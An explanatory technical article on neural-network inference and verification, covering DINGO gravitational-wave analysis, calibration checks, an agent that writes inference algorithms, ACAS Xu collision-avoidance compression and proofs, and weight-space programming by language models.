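The original DINGO needed a separate network for each combination of detectors and frequency range. Kofler and colleagues replaced its embedding network with a transformer. Their version, DINGO-T1, cuts the data into short segments and randomly drops some during training, so it can analyze an event when a detector is offline or a frequency band is too noisy to use. A single network analyzed 48 mergers with 17 such combinations.

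DINGO-T1's median efficiency was 4.2 percent, both overall and on the 30 events with data from three detectors. A baseline network with the older kind of embedding could analyze only those 30 events, and its median efficiency on them was 1.4 percent.

The 2022 figure was higher, at 10.9 percent, but that study used two detectors, and a third makes the posterior narrower and harder to learn. With the same two detectors, DINGO-T1 reached 11 percent. Kofler and colleagues also report a mistake in the 2022 likelihood, which is another difference between the studies.

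The 2022 study accounted for the window factor incorrectly. Before converting a stretch of data into frequencies, analysts fade it out at both ends with a smooth curve, called the window, because abrupt ends would create spurious frequencies. Fading also removes some of the noise power, and the window factor allows for this in the likelihood.

An error of this kind in effect rescales S(f), which divides every term of the likelihood. If the model assumed 5 percent too much noise power, for example, its posteriors would be about 2.5 percent too wide. Importance weighting would give even a perfect network's answer the wrong width, because the weights correct every answer towards the posterior of the likelihood as written.

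Kofler and colleagues think the mistake probably lowered the 2022 efficiencies. This is plausible if the simulated training noise had the right power, because the weights would then reflect a mismatch between simulator and likelihood as well as the network's own errors. A user would see only a lower efficiency and naturally blame the network. The comparison with the standard MCMC code also did not reveal the mistake, so either that code had the same mistake or the effect was too small to notice.

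Errors in a model's assumptions, called misspecification, can matter much more. The likelihood assumes steady Gaussian noise, and glitches violate that assumption, so analysts estimate the glitch and subtract it before they infer anything about the black holes. The method of subtraction can affect what they conclude about the shape of the orbit. An elongated orbit would suggest that the black holes met in a crowded environment such as a star cluster, since pairs that evolve in isolation have almost circular orbits by the time detectors can observe them. *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters as the origin* (Gupte, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data for GW200129 favoured an elongated orbit by a factor of about 6 with one method of subtracting the glitch and about 83,000 with another. Importance weights cannot show which method is right,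 because each produces a different data set with its own exact posterior.

### Loud signals and tests of relativity

Louder signals are harder for DINGO to analyze, even though they carry more information. In *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA*, Spadaro, Gair and colleagues (2026) trained a version for LISA, a planned space-based detector that will observe much heavier black holes. They tested it on three simulated signals. The efficiency was 50 percent at a signal-to-noise ratio of 87, 12 percent at 500, and 0.05 percent at 1,000, where 20,000 samples yielded 10 effective samples.

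The cause is training with the forward KL divergence, which tends to make an imperfect network's answer too broad. When the true posterior is very narrow, even a slightly too broad proposal puts most draws where the likelihood is negligible. DINGO-T1 showed the same pattern on simulated signals, with median efficiencies of 26.9, 6.8 and 3.3 percent for one, two and three detectors.

The loudest LISA signal also had a lower chirp mass than about 97 percent of the training examples. When Spadaro and colleagues raised the chirp mass and kept the loudness constant, the efficiency rose to 1.5 percent. Longer training did not help much.

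Excess breadth is the easier kind of error to handle. The network had still correctly narrowed the possibilities by a factor of about 10^13, and a conventional sampler could start from that narrower range. Taking more draws would also help. Weighting 20,000 draws took 10 to 15 seconds, so at the same efficiency, getting 1,000 effective samples would take around 20 minutes.

Su, Yang and Wang took this approach in *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (November 2026). They added six parameters to the usual 15, each allowing one term in the wave's phase to differ from the value general relativity predicts. If the theory is right, all six are zero. They applied the method to GW150914 and to GW250114, a similar merger whose signal was about three times as loud.

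| Signal | Draws | Sample efficiency | Effective samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA simulation, signal-to-noise 87 | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 |
| LISA simulation, signal-to-noise 500 | 20,000 | 12% | 2,400 |
| LISA simulation, signal-to-noise 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.05% | 10 |
| GW150914 with 21 parameters | 350,000 | 1.21% | 4,231 |
| GW250114 with 21 parameters | 2,500,000 | 0.041% | 1,037 |

The weighted results agreed closely with those of a standard sampler. They took 38 minutes for the first event and 4.4 hours for the second, compared with 177 and 238 hours for the standard sampler. These times exclude training, and each event had its own network, trained on about three million simulated signals. Processor time fell by less, from 499 hours to 74 for the first event and from 1,485 to 521 for the second.

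The speed mattered most for interpreting the GW150914 result. GW250114 was consistent with relativity, but for GW150914 the best-measured combination of the six parameters was slightly off zero, near the edge of the 90 percent interval. To find out how often noise alone would cause such an offset, Su and colleagues simulated and analyzed 1,000 similar signals that obeyed relativity, each with different noise. An offset at least as large appeared in 11.5 percent of them, so the offset in GW150914 is not evidence against relativity. A standard sampler, at 177 hours per signal, would have needed about 20 years to analyze them one after another.

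### Calibration when there is no likelihood

When a computer can't evaluate a simulator's likelihood, the main alternative to importance weights is simulation-based calibration, which tests the network on simulated data whose hidden causes are known. For a single parameter it works as follows:

1. Draw a true value from the prior and simulate data from it.
2. Give the data to the network and draw, say, 99 values from its posterior.
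3. Count how many of the 99 lie below the true value. This count is the rank, a number from 0 to 99.
4. Repeat for several hundred simulated data sets and plot the ranks.

If the network's posteriors are exact, the true value and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution given the data, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 99. Too many ranks near 0 and 99 mean the posteriors are too narrow, because the true value often falls outside them. Too many in the middle mean the posteriors are too wide, and too many at one end mean the estimates are biased.

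The test is quick with a trained network, and *BayesFlow 2* includes it in its standard diagnostics. The software's main example is a model of predators and prey, such as lynx and hares:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = −γy + δxy

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate α and predators die at rate γ, while β and δ set how much encounters between them reduce the prey and increase the predators. The simulator draws the four rates from a prior between 0.1 and 4, solves the equations, and records noisy counts at some of the time steps. The network has to recover the rates from the counts.

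The developers trained it in minutes on 10,000 simulations. The ranks stayed within the range expected from chance, and the average calibration error was between 0.008 and 0.021 for the four rates. To catch networks that merely repeat the prior, the software also reports posterior contraction, the proportion by which the data reduce a parameter's variance. It was about 0.93 for every rate, so the posteriors were roughly a quarter as wide as the prior.

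These results are good, but they are averages, which can hide individual failures. Spadaro and colleagues tested the calibration of their LISA network on 1,000 simulated signals, and the weighted posteriors passed for all 11 parameters. Yet the likelihood check identified about 10 individual signals for which the efficiency was below 1 percent. Ten cases in 1,000, however badly wrong, can shift the cumulative proportion of ranks by at most 0.01, while chance alone can easily shift it by 0.04 in a test of this size. Most of these signals were near the edges of the training range, and an astronomer who observed a merger of that kind would get no warning from the calibration plot.

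Calibration also tests the network only on data that the simulator can produce, so a network that is perfectly calibrated on simulated mergers can still give a nonsensical answer for a glitch. *BayesFlow 2* partly addresses this by comparing the network's condensed summary of the real data with its summaries of simulated data. If the real summary is an outlier, the user knows that the network is extrapolating. A user can also draw parameters from the posterior, rerun the simulator, and see whether the results resemble the observation. Both tests check the actual data set without needing a likelihood, but they cannot measure how far the network's posterior is from the exact one.

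### An agent that writes inference algorithms

DINGO's accuracy owes much to years of design work by specialists. In the 2022 study, the network repeatedly aligned the signal's arrival times at the different detectors, and without that step the efficiency for GW150914 fell from 28.8 to 1.48 percent. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of work in *Physics-Guided Recursive Self-Improvement of Amortized Bayesian Inference Across Physics*. In their system, PhyRSI, an AI agent writes an inference algorithm for a scientific field, tests it on simulated observations, uses the importance weights to work out why it fails, and rewrites it.

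The score rests on a mathematical bound that connects efficiency to the forward KL divergence. Over an unlimited number of draws,

KL(p ‖ q) ≤ −log(efficiency)

In the alarm example, an efficiency of 0.95 gives an upper limit of 0.05 nats on the divergence, which was actually 0.03. DINGO's median efficiency of 10.9 percent gives a limit of 2.2 nats. The agent can therefore measure progress towards the true posterior without having access to it. Software prevents the agent from reading the true parameters or any reference results. The software keeps a new algorithm only if the weights pass fixed thresholds and the ranks are uniform on held-out simulations. PhyRSI therefore combines the likelihood check with calibration.

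Liang and colleagues ran PhyRSI in six fields: planetary orbits, X-ray astronomy, neutron stars, thin films, nerve cells and predator–prey populations. For planets, the agent described the orbit by the position at the best-measured date, which removed awkward correlations between parameters. A joint analysis of six neutron stars that share the same unknown law of dense matter has 32 parameters, and small errors for each star multiply until the weights become useless. The agent's algorithm infers the shared law first and then treats the stars separately, since they are independent once that law is fixed. A physicist can check much of the agent's reasoning in the code, although the networks inside the algorithms are as opaque as DINGO's.

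The resulting algorithms analyzed 36 sets of real observations in a total of 48 seconds, while running one Markov chain for each would have taken about 90 days. Around 86 of those days come from ten nerve-cell recordings, for which each chain took more than 200 hours. The other 26 analyses would have taken less than four days together. The algorithms also ran on graphics processors and the chains on four ordinary cores, and the comparison leaves out training and the agent's search. The average divergence between PhyRSI and a Markov chain ranged from 0.13 to 0.66 thousandths of a nat, about the same as between two chains started from different random seeds.

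All 36 posteriors passed the likelihood check, which required at least 20,000 effective samples and no draw with more than a thousandth of the total weight. Liang and colleagues call passing "necessary, not sufficient", because the check cannot detect a peak that none of the algorithm's draws reach. In one of the predator–prey series, for example, two different cycle lengths fit the counts, and an algorithm that proposed only one of them could have scored well on the check.

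They took a small share of the draws from the prior instead of the network, so that every possibility had some chance of appearing. This helps less when the posterior is tiny. For the planet Beta Pictoris b, the posterior fills about 4 parts in 10^11 of the prior's volume, so only about one prior draw in 25 billion would land in a missed peak of that size. For the predator–prey data, they added a separate search for peaks that the network had missed. They also compared every posterior with long Markov chains, which do not depend on the network's proposals. The agreement makes a missed peak much less likely but does not rule it out, because Markov chains can miss peaks too, as Dax and colleagues point out.

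## The aircraft collision table that was replaced by neural networks

Astronomers who use DINGO can spend minutes or hours comparing the network's answer with the explicit model. A drone on course to hit another aircraft has one second for each decision, and the explicit model doesn't fit in the drone's memory. Engineers therefore have to check the network before flight, for every situation the drone could encounter. The standard test case for such checks is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems.

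### From a decision process to a table

ACAS Xu starts from a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the possible states of an encounter, the actions available, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. A near-collision carries a large negative reward and an unnecessary turn a small one. Dynamic programming turns the model into a score for every action a in every state s:

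Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, the sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The computer stores the scores in a table, and the aircraft looks up its current state and takes the action with the highest score. The table is already a form of amortization, because the computer has planned for every encounter in advance.

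Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list the seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading
- the drone's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

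There are five possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak left and weak right, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right, at 3 degrees per second.

Dynamic programming produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Removing states from regions where the scores vary smoothly leaves 120 million states with five scores each, which still take more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted to use existing equipment, and they judged 120 megabytes small enough for that.

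The compressed version has to reproduce both the scores and the best advisory, because ACAS Xu combines scores before choosing an advisory. Sensors are imprecise, so the system considers several states the aircraft might be in, weights each by its probability, and picks the advisory with the highest average score. With several intruders, it combines the scores for each one.

### Training the networks to keep the right advisory

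Julian and colleagues first tried decision trees, but trees of up to 100 megabytes chose the wrong advisory in more than 6 percent of states. A 2.4-megabyte neural network did so in about 2 percent.

The choice of training penalty strongly affected how often the network chose the same advisory as the table. Suppose the table scores a strong left turn at 10.0 and a weak left turn at 9.8. A network that outputs 9.8 and 10.0 reverses the order, while one that outputs 10.2 and 9.6 preserves it. Both have the same squared error, the usual penalty, because every score is off by 0.2. Julian and colleagues therefore increased the penalty whenever the network scored the best advisory too low or one of the other four too high. They made the extra factor four times larger for the best advisory, to balance the four others. In states where the table advises a turn, agreement between the network and the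 table rose from 72–74 percent to 90–94 percent.

The single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so 45 small networks replaced it, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each takes the other five inputs and has six hidden layers. Together they use about as much memory as the large network, and they run slightly faster than the table lookup.

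Training with the new penalty widened the gap between the scores of the best advisory and the next. Engineers tune ACAS Xu by adding small costs to the scores during operation, and with the wider gap these costs no longer changed the network's choice. Julian and colleagues fixed this by including the costs when they worked out which advisory the training should favour. They also found that the networks poorly approximated one penalty that switches on abruptly when two aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet. They removed this penalty from the training data and had the aircraft compute it from a formula instead.

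In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often, in 3.1 percent of encounters compared with 2.7 percent. But simulations can't cover every possible input, because the inputs are continuous.

### Proving a property by splitting cases

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that can prove statements about every input in a continuous region, and applies it to the 45 networks. In the version used there, each network has 300 hidden neurons, 50 per layer, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

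One of the ten properties they tested concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second
- intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second

For all such inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex searches for an input that meets these conditions but violates the requirement. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

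The search is possible because each neuron is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once we know which neurons are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard methods can solve linear inequalities efficiently. But 300 neurons have 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

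A network with one input, x, and two neurons shows how the proof works. One neuron outputs A = max(0, x), the other outputs B = max(0, −x), and the network outputs y = A + B. Suppose we want to prove that y stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1.

1. A and B each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This doesn't rule out 1.5.
2. If x is at least 0, then A = x and B = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
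3. If x is at most 0, then A = 0 and B = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every input and neither allows 1.5, so the property holds. Splitting on the first neuron also determined which case applied to the second, so the proof needed two cases instead of four.

Reluplex avoids even this much splitting when it can. Katz and colleagues use the same small network to ask whether some x between 0 and 1 makes y at least 0.5. The algorithm starts with every quantity at 0 and lets them disagree temporarily. It raises y to 0.5, which requires A to be 0.5, which in turn requires x to be 0.5. At that value B is 0 and everything agrees, so the algorithm has found an example without splitting. (The paper describes this network as always returning its input, but for negative inputs it returns −x.)

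For the aircraft networks, Reluplex split a neuron only after trying five times to repair it this way. After it split about 10 percent of the neurons, the resulting limits often determined the states of all the others. The method is still not guaranteed to be fast, because the general problem is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved.

Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks it was tested on, in just under eight hours. Checking a property about the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and the algorithm ran out of time on the other four. Another property requires the network to advise either "clear of conflict" or weak left when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and also disagreed with the table.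 These results are not quite certain, because the program used rounded arithmetic and only monitored the accumulated error.

Later work extended the method. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) found that 36 of the 45 networks break at least one property that applies to them, and added a correcting layer that makes all 45 comply. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the algorithm to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Li, Chen and colleagues address noisy inputs in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026). They divide the input space into boxes, prove that some are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe, and add up the probabilities of each kind. This gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network meets a property.

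### From single decisions to whole encounters

A network could satisfy the head-on property and still advise the turn too late. At the speeds the property specifies, the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. Whether they collide depends on a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the aircraft's positions and so affects the next advisory.

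Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the aircraft and the networks together. They made assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight. They then worked backwards from collisions:

1. Take every state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and divide these states into about 1.27 million small sets.
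2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states in which they would have issued the advisory that led to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If the search reaches that distance, it has found a path from a normal start to a collision. To keep the number of network runs finite, Bak and Tran rounded the states to a grid. They took this idea from *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), which rounds the inputs and checks several properties at once by running the network at every grid point. Because rounding changes the system, Bak and Tran replayed each collision path with the original networks.

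Bak and Tran usually found real collisions within a minute. In one, the drone turned as soon as the intruder came into range but was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the drone was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the network turned it back into that path. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

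Compression may not have caused all of these collisions. The table could also fail to protect a slow drone that gets its first warning too late. But the drone that turned back did not need to turn. A good average in simulations can hide such a case, because a system can prevent many collisions while causing a few.

Random simulation rarely finds these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number Julian and colleagues had used in their first evaluation. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were climbing or descending towards each other, 100 batches contained only about seven collisions in total. The fastest drone to collide in any simulation was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

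The same search can also prove safety. For drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, it checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. The proof applies to the system with rounded inputs. Few drones reach these speeds, which are close to the speed of sound.

### Keeping the table where the network fails

Another approach is to treat the table as the specification and require agreement with it everywhere. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a hybrid of table and network that does this, which later work calls a Safety Net. The design divides the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the table. For each box, a verification program tries to prove that every advisory the network could give inside it also appears in the table for that box. If the proof fails,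 the aircraft keeps the table's entries for that box. In flight, a small program checks whether the current state lies in one of the stored boxes and uses the network only if it doesn't.

To make verification manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only aircraft at the same altitude, which left 304,000 boxes. In most of these, the table gives a single advisory, which the network must match. In the others, the network may give any advisory that the table contains for that box. A fast approximate verifier settled most boxes in about a quarter of an hour, and exact solvers such as Reluplex took two to three days on the rest.

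*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports the sizes of the two best designs. One had 122 megabytes of networks, which agreed with the table 95.4 percent of the time, and 162 kilobytes of stored entries. The other had 218 megabytes of networks, which agreed 95.8 percent of the time, and 39 kilobytes of stored entries. The stored entries take up little space partly because they cover only one pair of speeds.

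In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published their own Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They trained the networks to output only the best advisory, which reduced errors at least tenfold, particularly in smaller networks. They then ran the networks at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. For comparison, the last column of the table below gives the calculated size of a plain list that uses one byte for the advisory at each grid point.

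| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct without the stored entries | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Whole Safety Net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 gibibytes that a full ACAS X table needs, and report a reduction of almost a thousandfold for HCAS. But HCAS is a much smaller problem than full ACAS X, since both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain list of its advisories would take less than half the space of the Safety Net, and for VCAS the list would take less than a sixth.

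Most of the VCAS total is overhead. Each stored entry takes about 280 bytes, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a simpler format would reduce the Safety Net to 20 MiB. That would be smaller than the list at one byte per point, but four bits per point are enough to distinguish nine advisories, which would reduce the list to about 17 MiB.

The 2026 guarantee is also weaker than the original in one respect, because Christensen and colleagues checked only the grid points, whereas Damour and colleagues proved agreement over whole boxes, including the points between grid points. The aircraft therefore has to round its state to the nearest grid point before it uses the network.

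### An exact compression without a network

In April 2026, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues showed in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that the advisories can be compressed much further without any errors. A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions in which paths that lead to the same remaining questions merge. It is one of the exact compiled forms used in knowledge compilation. For example, the formula "(x and y) or (y and z)" has eight possible inputs, so a table for it needs eight rows, but a diagram that starts with y needs only three questions. If y is false, the formula is false. If y is true, the diagram asks about x, and it asks about z only if x is false. The size of the diagram depends on the order of the questions, and the order x, y, z would need four.

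Boniol and colleagues encoded each of about 90 million states in 30 bits and built a diagram for each of the five previous advisories. They numbered the values so that neighbouring values differ in only one bit. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so this numbering allows their paths through the diagram to merge. For one table, a software search for a better order in which to test the bits reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

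Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, and all five together take up about 12. The team confirmed that the resulting program gives the table's advisory in every state. On a small embedded computer, a decision took an average of 7 microseconds with the diagram and 514 with a network.

They also measured how often five of the 45 original networks match the tables. The networks matched in 92 to 99 percent of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where it requires a manoeuvre. An overall average hides this difference because most states need no action. Beyond 10,000 feet, for example, Damour and colleagues found that about 95 percent of the advisories are "clear of conflict", so a network that always gave that advisory would match the tables in about 95 percent of those states.

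The new figures are much lower than the 90–94 percent that Julian and colleagues reported for turns, but theirs was for the single large network, which could be more accurate than the small ones. Boniol and colleagues' table also has 90 million states for each previous advisory, while the earlier one had about 24 million, so some of the disagreement may be between versions of the table. A strong left in place of a weak left is also a less serious disagreement than a failure to turn.

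A decision diagram makes it easy to check properties. The program combines the diagram with the conditions of a property and the negation of its requirement, and if no state satisfies all three, the property holds. Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties from Katz and colleagues and found that four fail in at least one of the five tables. One of these requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. It holds if the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", the only case Katz and colleagues had tested, but fails if the drone was already turning right. A network that satisfied this property everywhere would have to disagree with the table, so engineers have to decide whether they want a proof of the property or a proof that the network agrees with the table.

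In the diagrams, the software put the time until loss of vertical separation near the end of the questions, which suggests that this time affects the advisory less than the other inputs do. Boniol and colleagues infer that it was probably a poor choice of variable for dividing the work among 45 networks. The full program, at about 1.5 million lines of code, is much less readable than the diagrams.

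### When a network is worth having

There is little reason to use a neural network for ACAS Xu if an aircraft needs only the best advisory. Five advisories fit in three bits, so even an uncompressed list for the original 120 million states would take 45 megabytes, well under the 120 megabytes that the designers considered acceptable. The decision diagrams are even smaller, and they are exact and fast.

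The reason to use the original networks is that they provide scores, which the decision diagrams don't store. Without scores, Boniol and colleagues' version can handle only one intruder at a time and can't average over several possible positions when the sensors are uncertain. Adding the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The Safety Nets of Christensen and colleagues have the same limitation, because their networks output only the advisory. There is still no exact replacement for the original networks that provides scores in a few megabytes.

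A network's scores also vary smoothly between grid points, while the table uses the nearest point. In one simulated encounter, the network warned the drone seven seconds earlier than the table did and avoided a near-collision. An exact copy of the table would lose this advantage, and a Safety Net is designed to remove this kind of disagreement with the table. But the smooth network is harder to check, and Bak and Tran could prove safety only after rounding its inputs.

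ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for crewed aircraft, advises only climbs and descents, and conventional compression was enough for its tables. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that regulators approved ACAS Xa for European airspace in March 2025 and that it is now replacing the older system on commercial aircraft.

All the exact methods depend on having few inputs. Three more inputs with 40 values each would make the ACAS Xu table 64,000 times larger. DINGO reads about 8,000 frequencies from each detector, so nobody could build a table of its answers and compress it, or check the network by running it on every possible input.

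## Networks whose weights are written from a specification

In November 2026, a short program proved in a tenth of a second that a neural network correctly classifies every 16-digit card number as valid or invalid. There are 10^16 such numbers, far too many to run through the network one at a time. The proof was possible because a language model had set the network's weights from a description of the validity rule, without any training, and the weights were simple enough to reason about.

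### From RASP to weight-space programming

RASP is a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. For example, a RASP program can compute, at each letter of a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It first turns each letter into 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, which a transformer's feed-forward layer can do. For each position, it then selects all positions up to and including that one and averages their values, which an attention layer can do. For the text "axxb", the output is 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

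Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) explains that Tracr was meant to supply networks with known mechanisms, so that researchers could test interpretability methods on them. Someone still has to write the RASP program. The resulting transformers are also small, and *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) points out that they lack the normalization steps of real language models.

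On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT reported in a blog post that a language model can write a network's weights without a compiler. They called this weight-space programming. In their best-known example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. The network scored 517, while one of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning.

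Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the experiment and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They consider the comparison with training weak, because a well-tuned version of the same training method has reached about 679 elsewhere. They also ruled out that Astra had memorized a Breakout network. When they asked for networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, which exist nowhere else, the new networks averaged 515. Within weeks, *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) applied the method to steering a real tractor.

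The written networks look very different from trained ones. Astra's Breakout network in the original post has only 815 nonzero weights. Its first layer computes where the ball will land, and its second moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to translate the network back into Python without running it, and both programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

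Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, shows how a rule becomes weights. Suppose a taxi should act only if it has at least 4 units of fuel. Two neurons can test this:

max(0, fuel − 3) − max(0, fuel − 4)

This is 3 − 2 = 1 with 6 units of fuel, 1 − 0 = 1 with 4 units, and 0 − 0 = 0 with 3 units. A neuron in the next layer combines two such conditions, a and b, by computing max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. A large weight from that neuron to one output then selects the action.

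### Rounding and the limit of 2^24

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, asked when one can prove that a network written from a specification is exactly right. In their version of the method, the language model reads a specification in plain language and, without seeing any training data, writes a short Python program that fills in the weights of a fixed network. The proof has to cover the network as it runs on a computer, including rounding error. In the Reluplex proofs for the aircraft networks, this error was only monitored.

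Most networks run in float32, a number format that keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24, which is 16,777,216, but it can't represent 16,777,217. Suppose a neuron has to add three terms:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 1. A computer that adds from left to right first gets 16,777,217, rounds it to 16,777,216, and ends with 0. A computer that cancels the two large terms first gets 1. Different chips and software libraries add in different orders, so a network could pass a test of every input on one machine and fail the same test on another.

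The theorem in *Spec2Weights* shows that this cannot happen if the absolute values of each neuron's terms add up to at most 2^24 for every input. The example fails this condition because its total is 33,554,433. When the condition holds, no partial sum can exceed 2^24 in any order, so every step is exact. Trying every input on one machine then proves the result for every machine that uses ordinary float32 arithmetic.

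The condition also applies to some fractions. If all the terms are multiples of 1/16, the limit is 2^24 sixteenths, or 1,048,576. Trained weights would rarely meet the condition, because they are arbitrary fractions that use most of the available digits. Written weights are mostly small whole numbers, and the largest total in the network for card numbers is 44,405.

Some written networks use weights such as 0.01, which has no finite binary form. For these networks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the error. Their network for reading Roman numerals is off by at most 0.0088 before it rounds to a whole number, which is below the 0.5 needed to change the answer.

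### Proofs that cover more inputs than anyone could run

The simplest way to certify that a network matches its specification is to test every input. One network performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers, which gives 327,680 cases. Another chooses an output port for each of the 2^32 internet addresses. Its nonzero weights connect to only 20 bits of the address, and no route in the specification depends on the other 12, so testing about a million patterns is enough. Other tasks need an argument that covers many inputs at once.

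| Task | Inputs covered | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 327,680 | Try every input | 4.5 s |
| Internet routing | 2^32 addresses | Try all patterns of the 20 bits that matter | 23 s |
| Card-number checksum | 10^16 numbers | Dynamic programming, 145 states | 0.1 s |
| Validity of a filled Sudoku grid | 9^81 grids | Compare the weights with a pattern that counting proves correct | under 1 s |
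| Whether a chess king is in check | All boards with one white king and the kings apart | Logic solver | 63 s |
| Shortest paths | Graphs of every size, distances up to 4,096 | Induction | 2 s |
| Genes in DNA | Sequences of every length | Search of 3 states | under 1 s |

The card-number rule is the Luhn checksum, which catches most typing mistakes. Starting with the first of the 16 digits, one doubles every other digit and adds the digits of any two-digit result, so 7 becomes 14 and then 5. The number is valid if the resulting digits and the unchanged ones add up to a multiple of 10. For example, 4539 1488 0343 6467 is valid because its total is 80.

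In the written network, each weight in the first layer is the contribution of one digit in one position. A 7 in the first position has a weight of 5, and a 7 in the second has a weight of 7. Every active neuron in the hidden layer therefore receives the same total S, shifted by a different amount. Three such neurons are enough to recognise a total of 80:

max(0, S − 79) − 2 max(0, S − 80) + max(0, S − 81)

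This is 1 if S is 80 and 0 for every other whole number. At 81, for example, it is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. A row of these detectors at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 140 recognises every valid number.

The proof uses dynamic programming. A program goes through the number digit by digit and records only the distinct states. A state consists of the values that have reached the hidden neurons and the correct remainder after division by 10. After one digit there are 10 states, because the total can be anything from 0 to 9. After two digits there are 19, and after all 16 there are 145, because the total lies between 0 and 144. The program extends every state in ten ways at each digit, which takes 10,960 steps in total. It then checks the network's answer in each of the 145 final states. All the answers are correct, and every card number ends in one of these states, so the network is right on all 10^16 card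 numbers.

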